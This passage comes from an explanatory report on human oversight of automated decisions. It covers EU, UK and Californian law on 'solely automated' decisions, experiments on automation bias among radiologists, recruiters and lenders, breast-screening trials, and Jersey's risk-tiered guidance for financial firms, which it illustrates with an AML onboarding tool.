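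A third dispute concerns drivers' pay rather than their removal. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a 2026 summary of a writ in a Dutch collective action, sets out a foundation's claim that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets the pay for each ride and chooses the driver. The claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures.

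Human review is hardly practical for assigning rides, because a passenger will not wait while an employee chooses a driver. If the court finds that Article 22 applies, the case may depend on whether automation is necessary for the drivers' contracts. The 2023 rulings give the foundation's case some support. In *Between Humans and Machines*, Biber (2024) reads the three linked judgments against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, as also treating ride assignment and price calculation as automated decisions.

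The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk rules. According to PPC Land, the new Article 22 would let a company fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Uber would have had a stronger defence under that text, at least for decisions it could show were necessary for its contracts with drivers.

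### When the score is the decision

Uber's software and risk team belonged to the same company, but often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. Each can then say that the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a private German agency that predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. Biber writes that in 2018 someone with a negative score asked the agency to explain it, and that SCHUFA described only the basics of its method because it regarded the rest as a commercial secret. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

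The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because the agency could say that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the lender's human decision added very little.

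The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. How often a lender agrees with the score can be a misleading measure of reliance. Loan officers who study every file and agree with an excellent score 97 times in 100 look the same in the statistics as officers who read nothing. Telling them apart requires checking what the officers considered and how they handled the difficult files.

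The ruling applies well beyond credit. For example, when recruiters never open a candidate's application, a CV tool's score almost entirely decides the outcome. Whether the employer or the software company is then responsible under Article 22 depends on who controls how the data is used.

### The UK and California write the test down

The EU's test comes from the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, and from guidelines and judgments that interpret it. The UK and California set out more of the test in the rules themselves.

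The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

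The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, had already set out in its AI guidance what makes someone a real reviewer. The reviewer weighs and interprets the system's recommendation, considers all the available input data and other factors, and has the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The regulator has been revising its guidance to fit the new Act, but the older description still shows fairly well what it has expected.

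California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use. Those decisions include lending, housing, hiring and suspending contractors. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company using it can avoid them only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

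| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role required | A competent person with authority who considers other factors | Meaningful involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result |
| Consequence if it is missing | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data | Notice, a right to an explanation and often a right to opt out |
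| Position in December 2026 | Applies since May 2018, with a proposal to amend it | Applies since February 2026 | Deadline for existing uses is 1 January 2027 |

The UK, EU and Californian tests for human review differ less than the consequences of failing them. A UK company whose reviewer fails the test can usually keep making decisions the same way if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An EU company must stop unless an exception applies. A Californian company may be able to avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

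The UK's approach relies heavily on what happens after the decision, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is doubtful about existing protections. In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee lists the limits of human oversight among the problems that arise once organisations deploy AI, along with a lack of transparency and of effective remedies. Its wider findings suggest why a reviewer may struggle. It describes AI systems as opaque, so nobody can see clearly why they produced a result, and warns that harm can spread very quickly and on a huge scale. It also heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A manager who receives such a flag without reasons has little to check it against.

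Like the EDPS, the committee found that the people affected often do not know that AI is being used. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. The committee calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

### Two minutes and a score

Suppose a delivery platform's software gives each courier a fraud score, and an employee decides whether to close the courier's account. The employee sees only the score and is allowed to overrule it. At two minutes per case, the employee reviews 240 couriers in an eight-hour day without breaks.

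A court would very probably treat the decision as solely automated. Under the EU's approach, a real reviewer needs authority and factors other than the score to consider, and the employee has only the authority. The employee can only apply a cut-off, for example by closing every account above 90, which the software could do just as well. *SCHUFA* supports the same conclusion, because a person who has only the score can hardly avoid drawing strongly on it.

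The platform would then need an exception. It could argue that automated checks are necessary for its contracts with couriers, but this is harder to believe when it already pays someone to look at each case. If it did qualify, it would have to offer human intervention to couriers who asked for it, which the same employee could not provide with the same two minutes and the same number.

The UK test probably leads to the same result. A fraud score is a form of profiling, and here the decision is based only on that score. The employee also does not meet the regulator's description, because they have none of the input data to consider. In the UK, however, the platform could normally keep the process if it added the safeguards, so a courier in Leeds might have to contest a closure that would have been unlawful in Lyon.

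Under California's rules, the employee clearly has authority to change the result, and may know how to interpret the score if the platform has provided training. The employee must also consider any other relevant information. The platform could argue that there is none, but that would be hard to defend when it holds delivery records and could ask the courier what happened. Because the employee reads only the score, they fail this requirement and therefore the whole test.

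More information might fix the arrangement, but more time alone would not, because an employee who sees only one number can judge the case no better in ten minutes than in two. None of the three laws sets a minimum time. Two minutes could be plenty to check a photograph that plainly shows the parcel on the right doorstep, but would be far too short to review a suspected fraud spread over three months of deliveries. The platform should therefore set the time by the type of case and let the employee put a case aside when the evidence needs longer.

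The organisation should also collect the evidence that Uber could not produce, by counting how often employees overrule the score and keeping a short note of what they looked at in each case. If they never disagree with the score in 10,000 cases, the software may be extremely accurate or the employees may have stopped checking. The notes may not show which, but a test using cases with known errors could. In its draft guidance, as described by PPC Land, the Dutch authority also expects reviewers to be able to overrule the score and to use that power when a case warrants it.

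The best-supported change would be to ask couriers for their side before closing an account. Uber had interviewed the one driver who lost in court, but none of the three who won.

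## Experiments on people who check algorithms

The Dutch judges had to work out from Uber's own evidence whether its employees influenced decisions. Researchers can test reviewers directly by giving them deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they correct it. In most of these experiments, people miss many of the errors, and in some they also reject much of the sound advice. Results vary a lot with the task and how the organisation arranges the work, and a very large medical trial had a much better outcome.

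Lawmakers mostly wrote oversight into law without consulting this research. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials may still depart from the software's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that a person can tell good advice from bad, which Green concluded people mostly can't do reliably.

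### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. A loan officer makes an error of omission by approving a fraudulent application because the software raised no alert. If the officer refuses a sound applicant on the software's advice, despite having the applicant's healthy bank statements at hand, that is an error of commission.

Reasonable trust explains most of this better than laziness does. A reviewer who has seen a system get 200 cases right has good reason to trust it on the next one. If the system errs once in 100 cases and the reviewer handles 50 a day, an error turns up about every second day, and finding it means reading the other 99 cases with the same care. On most days, a reviewer who skims gets the same results as one who reads closely, and finishes sooner. Heavy workloads make skimming more likely. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation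 or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and large caseloads.

Checking can also be harder than doing the work, since staff must find mistakes in a system that their organisation bought because it outperforms them. Green takes this point from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation".

People who override an algorithm may also face extra work or legal risk. Some US agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, which makes it easier to agree. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, but also for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The second risk gives doctors a reason to follow recommendations they doubt.

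Some of this may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Green reports that US judges frequently overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers who often override an algorithm are therefore using their authority, but not necessarily well.

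### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

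| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the left-hand column includes any help from correct ones. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the ratings and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems on the market. Frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so they might be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion from a real system that is nearly always right. But they may also take more care when a patient is waiting for the result.

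*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercially available tool instead of invented suggestions. It recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, the tool missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

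They coped much better with false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the cases where the tool had marked something harmless, up from 21% without the tool. A mark gives readers a specific place to check and a claim to reject, which they lack when the tool misses a cancer. The readers' eyes settled slightly less often on images with missed cancers (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), but this change was small compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The study was a small pilot, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with the tool's errors.

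False AI findings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones in one small experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

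### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory system

Overseers are supposed to protect people's rights as well as catch factual errors. The European Commission's research centre tested whether they do. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to build models that predicted how an applicant would perform.

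In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. One group of 460 worked alone. Another 474 had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups what their system did, and warned the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

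The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

The professionals often disagreed with the AI, however, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. The AI's discrimination still came through in their choices, because a modest push in the same direction across many decisions is enough to affect the overall result. Oversight can therefore fail even when reviewers think for themselves.

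Their pay probably contributed. They earned more when the chosen applicant performed well but nothing extra for being fair, and most would have earned the most by following the AI every time, whichever version they had. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. Many real overseers face the same pressures from their pay and their employers.

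In an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI models biased towards candidates of certain races. People followed the biased recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. That figure is the top of the range, so it is not directly comparable with the 55% in the European experiment, but in both experiments the biased advice influenced people's final choices.

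More encouragingly, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no selective adherence, the habit of following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They tested the civil servants shortly after a scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness of discrimination can help reduce selective adherence.

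### When a reviewer makes things worse

Whether a reviewer improves the results depends partly on how accurate the system already is. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overrides 3% of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 29 cases. Errors rise from 20 to 39. If the model had got 200 cases wrong, the same reviewer would have corrected 100 and overridden 24 correct decisions, and errors would have fallen to 124.

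*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

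Most of those experiments predate generative AI. In an update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer studies, all on generative systems. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

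Which of the two comparisons matters to a bank depends on how it makes decisions now. If its loan officers decide unaided, giving them a model will probably improve their decisions. If it already has a model that is more accurate than its officers, letting them change the model's results may lower accuracy.

These averages need to be applied with care because they combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and because results vary enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of their agents' work by hand. Average performance is a further problem for oversight because it counts errors of the same kind equally, however serious they are. A reviewer who makes a few extra small mistakes may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous payment.

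### Reviewing a language model

Language models give reasons for their conclusions, which makes them pleasant to work with and quite hard to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians used GPT-4, and the other half used only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

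The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez suggests another explanation, that a box around a suspicious spot takes seconds to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, physicians who could reliably spot the model's errors would have little need for it.

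Another trial tested how well physicians reason when a language model makes mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Half received the model's ordinary suggestions, while the others received suggestions with serious clinical errors planted in three of the six cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training reduced the effect of the errors. But training did not prevent it, which should worry employers that rely on a training certificate to show that their overseers are competent.

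The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the earlier findings and add detail. Trained people still follow wrong advice when it comes from a language model, and experienced readers can dismiss a false alarm yet miss what the system does not mark. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so they presumably make fewer errors. This helps the people affected but gives reviewers less practice at finding errors.

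### What the Swedish trial did differently

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to screening by radiologists working with AI or to a control group in which two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe.

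Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists also did about 44% fewer readings.

The trial mainly tested whether the AI-supported group would have appreciably more interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. That group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial shows that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure.

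The raw counts are also a reason for caution. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, the control group probably had a similar number of undetected cancers. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

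The radiologists did much more than sign off the AI's outputs. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI helped direct the radiologists' attention, but a radiologist still looked at every woman's images before she received her result, whereas an employee who sees only a fraud score has nothing comparable to examine.

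The highlights were also easy to check, because radiologists already had the skill to judge whether a marked area was a tumour. The organisers followed the women for two years, so they could count the cancers that the whole screening process missed. By contrast, few employers or lenders know what happened to the people they turned down.

The trial does not show which of these features produced the benefit. It took place in one country with one AI system, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. In another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

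In the UK project GEMINI, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two readers assess each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settles any disagreement. If they decide not to recall the woman but the AI would, two or three senior readers look again with the AI's marks. This prevents the first readers from relying on the AI and limits the senior readers' work to cases where another look might change the decision.

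The rule for settling disagreements between the human reader and the AI can also change the result. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of different workflows, found that using AI to sort cases by risk kept cancer detection steady and cut recalls by 11%. When AI replaced one of the human readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The outliers were studies that recalled a woman if either the human reader or the AI recommended it.

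### False assurance and the nearest worker

Green argues that if reviewers often fail, a law that requires them can make matters worse. For example, an agency may want to use a tool that the public distrusts. If the law allows the tool as long as a person makes the final decision, the objections may die down. But if that person can't correct the tool's errors, people are subject to a flawed system that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

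Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, in which case all the worries about its accuracy return.

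The other harm is that blame falls on whoever was closest to the decision. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The system's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. He draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame as the front of a car takes the impact, protecting what lies behind.

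Wilson, Swana and colleagues extend the complaint to marketing in *Humanwashing* (2026). They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the vague environmental claims companies make about their products, and advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

Defenders of oversight can argue that accuracy is only one of its purposes. Someone who has lost a benefit may want a person to hear their side, and may know something that isn't in the data. Green cites work arguing that individual justice requires human judgement, and research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He objects, however, that a review on request helps only people with the knowledge and means to ask for it. This is a strong reason to tell people about the decision and make appeals easy, but a weaker reason to drop the reviewer, who often has new information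 in an appeal and so does more than second-guess a score.

People may also catch gross failures even if they miss subtle ones. Most of the experiments use plausible errors, and an officer who would accept a slightly wrong credit score might still notice a mortgage offer to a child. Some real-world evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores reports of possible child neglect and abuse. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the model's errors.

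This defence works for single cases but not for error rates. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and had not noticed these error rates. A loan officer who reads files one at a time can miss a discriminatory pattern in the same way.

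Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green does not want governments to leave decisions to software alone, and he leaves open how far better design can improve oversight. His argument is therefore strongest against using a reviewer as an excuse for a bad tool, and much weaker where the tool is good and the reviewer has something to add.

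### Which measures have evidence behind them

Green cites two experimental studies in which joint decisions improved when reviewers formed a view before seeing the system's advice. GEMINI's first readers follow a stricter version of this rule. It saves little labour because the reviewer still does the whole task, so most organisations would probably reserve it for important cases or a random sample.

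Dividing the work between people and AI also looks promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where each handled different parts of a task, but they warn that this is an association and may reflect other features of those experiments. In a bank, the model could score the standard data while the officer checks documents the model cannot read well, such as proof of foreign income.

Experience helps, though how much is unclear, and experienced staff cost more. Organisations that assign reviews to their newest staff are choosing the people most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The evidence for training alone is weaker. Green reports that it reduces some aspects of automation bias without eliminating it, and the results for physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training are consistent with this. In the résumé experiment, bias fell by 13% when people first did a shorter exercise,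 a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. Both findings can be true because, if a system is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their average score and may also make them accept more of its errors. An organisation that wants better decisions overall might therefore welcome explanations, but one worried about rare, serious errors should test them first.

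Other proposals are sensible but have less evidence behind them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch recommends showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment did not test these ideas. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions turned out, but nobody has yet measured the effect of either.

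Reviewers also need to check cases the system doesn't flag. The eye-tracking researchers suggest setting tools to miss less, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But extra marks slow readers down. They took a median of 34 seconds on a case with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases, like the low-scoring CVs at the logistics firm, gives reviewers another chance to find what the system missed.

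An employer can use known-error tests to measure how well its own recruiters perform, which these findings don't show. The logistics firm could also have its recruiters grade every tenth CV before seeing the tool's score, then compare those grades with the ones they give when they see the score first. If seeing the score first moves their grades towards it and the hires get no better, the recruiters are showing automation bias. The exercise would take a few hours per vacancy and would keep the recruiters in practice for when the tool is unavailable.

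## Jersey's guidance for financial firms: matching oversight to risk and proving it

Known-error tests take staff time, and a firm with forty AI tools cannot run one for each. The Jersey regulator's guidance helps firms decide which uses need close human attention and what evidence to keep.

The JFSC published the guidance on 14 July 2026, according to Channel Eye's *Financial services regulatory summary* (2026). The guidance creates no new requirements, so a supervisor who found a badly overseen AI tool would presumably rely on one of the firm's existing duties, such as preventing money laundering.

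Under the JFSC's guidance, human oversight can range from periodic checks to mandatory approval, and a firm should match the level to the risk and impact of each AI use. For a low-risk tool, someone might check a few outputs every quarter. The guidance excludes established statistical models that other rules already cover, such as insurers' capital models and routine actuarial work.

The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *AI in financial services*, published in May, sets out five principles that cover most of what a firm would do with any important technology. Someone must own each AI use and answer for it. The firm must protect its systems and data, keep meeting its regulatory duties, treat customers fairly, and be able to explain AI-assisted outcomes to a reasonable degree. Unlike older technology, an AI system may not produce the same output every time, which makes consistent and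 explainable results harder to achieve. The paper gives this as a reason for human oversight.

### The materiality ladder

An appendix to the guidance sorts AI uses into three levels of impact. A use at the top level is a material AI use case, meaning that its failure or misuse could seriously affect customers, regulated activity or the firm. The level depends in large part on four of the factors considered.

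| Factor | Low impact | Medium impact | Higher impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer impact | None, or only indirect | Indirect but real, or direct with meaningful human review | Direct and significant, or hard to put right |
| Autonomy | None | Supports a person's decision | High, with little human intervention in real time |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct or stop | Correction takes effort | Hard to undo quickly |
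| Third-party reliance | Limited and non-critical | A material supplier or outsourced model | Critical dependence on an outside provider |

The other factors are regulatory reporting, financial crime, data sensitivity and complexity. The JFSC says the ladder is not a checklist and that some factors will not matter for some uses. The JFSC gives no rule for combining the factors, so a firm whose tool is simple but hard to reverse has to make a judgement and record its reasons.

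A tool that tidies the wording of staff notices would be low impact. The firm enters it in the AI register, names an owner, makes basic checks on the supplier and the data, gives users some guidance, tests the tool before use and reviews it from time to time. Nobody has to approve each notice. Elsewhere the JFSC describes the register as a record of material uses only, which is not quite consistent with registering low-impact ones. A firm would do better to list every tool, because it would struggle to show that it had judged a tool immaterial if it had no record of it.

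In one of the JFSC's scenarios, which would probably be medium impact, a firm uses generative AI to organise and draft the narrative parts of a regulatory report, and takes every figure from approved internal data. Staff check the draft against those data, look for invented content and record their sign-off. For medium-impact uses, the JFSC suggests formal internal approval, a documented risk assessment, structured testing, defined human oversight, written limits on use, an escalation route for incidents and closer checks on suppliers. If the firm let the model supply the figures and filed the report unread, the use would move up a level.

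The higher level would include a model that refuses loans with little human involvement. For such uses, the JFSC suggests that senior people approve the use and that someone independent validates or challenges it. The firm should monitor the system and control changes more strictly, tighten its supplier controls, keep an explicit fallback or manual override, and reassess the use periodically. It should also be ready to show a supervisor its governance and records. The JFSC also wants stronger controls for AI agents that act without real-time approval.

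The weakness in Jersey's tiered approach is that human review can lower a tool's level. A tool that directly affects customers can count as medium if a person meaningfully reviews its output, and the JFSC's glossary lists the strength of human checks as a factor in assessing materiality. Under the EU AI Act, the CV tool's provider cannot use human review to leave the high-risk category. Jersey's approach is sensible where the review works, because the risk is smaller. But a firm that overrates its reviewers will also choose lighter testing and monitoring, making it less likely to discover its mistake.

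Firms have a financial reason to use human oversight only where it helps. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter in The Business Times, cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one AI customer-service agent in banking, compared with 20 to 25% for the AI's own processing. The letter recommends asking which risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce, and whether it does.

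### One onboarding tool, from approval to override

Suppose a Jersey fund administrator takes on 1,000 new investors a year. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require it to establish who each investor is, who really owns any company involved and where the money came from. The administrator buys a tool that reads passports, ownership charts and bank letters, lists missing documents and possible red flags, and suggests a rating of standard or higher risk. The first scenario in the JFSC's guidance involves a similar tool, and the JFSC considers its use potentially appropriate because the tool supports human judgement and the firm stays responsible for the final decision.

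Before approving the tool, the administrator has to choose its level. The ladder puts tools that support the detection of financial crime at medium, but also lists AML use under higher impact, so this tool could fit either. Higher is the safer choice because a missed red flag could lead the firm to accept criminal money, which it cannot easily undo. After someone outside the project has challenged the case, senior managers approve the tool and record why they chose that level.

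The administrator might then fill in the register entry as follows, using the main fields the JFSC lists and adding its own rows for limits and fallback.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Reads new investors' documents, lists gaps and red flags, suggests a risk rating |
| Type of AI, in plain terms | A language model that reads documents |
| System and supplier | Product name and version; outside supplier under contract |
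| Main data | Identity documents, ownership charts, bank letters, sanctions lists |
| Accountable person | Head of financial crime compliance |
| Impact level | Higher |
| Human oversight | An analyst approves each standard-risk file; a senior officer decides each higher-risk file |
| Limits of use | May not accept or reject an investor |
| Fallback | Manual document checklist |
| Last review | 1 October 2026 |

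The entry is short enough for a board member to read. The line on oversight is probably the most useful because it commits the firm to something a supervisor can check. Writing "human in the loop" instead would commit the firm to very little.

The administrator then tests the tool on cases with known red flags. It could use 100 old files, 40 of which contained a problem that its compliance team eventually found. The files should include hard cases, such as an owner hidden behind two companies or a name spelled differently from the sanctions list. The administrator counts missed flags and false alarms separately, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a missed flag may let a criminal become a client. It also has to keep the sanctions lists current, or the tool will clear people whom a government sanctioned last week.

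Analysts handle the standard-risk files, and a suitably skilled senior officer decides the others. This uses scarce expertise efficiently, but the tool's own rating determines which files the officer sees. If the tool misses a red flag, the investor's file may go to a less experienced analyst, who may be reassured by its standard-risk rating. The administrator can reduce this risk by also sending the senior officer a random sample of standard-risk files.

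For each file, the firm records the main inputs and outputs and any override. The record for one investor might show that version 3.2 of the tool read four documents and suggested standard risk. The analyst raised the rating to higher risk because the ownership chart accounted for only 70% of the shares. The senior officer asked for the missing names, received no answer and declined the investor. A supervisor can follow that decision without interviewing anyone.

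Oversight continues after launch. In another JFSC scenario, a fraud-detection model performs well at first but gets worse as criminals change their methods, and the firm notices only after a significant fraud. To avoid this, a firm can track missed cases and false alarms against agreed limits, retrain the model, and have people review more of the work when performance drops. Staff also need a manual process for when the supplier's service fails.

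### Rebuilding a decision and explaining it

The declined investor's file is auditable if the firm can reconstruct what the tool suggested and what the analyst changed, and explainable if the firm can say why the tool suggested a standard risk rating, for example because it treated the ownership chart as complete. The JFSC does not expect firms to understand every technical detail of a model.

A firm might keep a perfect record of a rating that nobody can explain. Or it might be able to explain how the tool generally weighs ownership and source of wealth, but have no copy of what the tool produced for this investor in March. Running the file through the tool again may not reproduce that output, because a language model can give a different answer the second time, so the firm needs to save the output when the analyst sees it.

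Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy a duty to record events and still fail as evidence of oversight. Suppose the administrator's log shows that the tool gave an investor a standard rating at 14:02, that the firm opened the account at 14:03 and that its permissions allowed both actions. A supervisor still could not tell from the log whether a person could have intervened, because it does not record who had authority to stop the account opening or whether that person had a realistic chance to do so.

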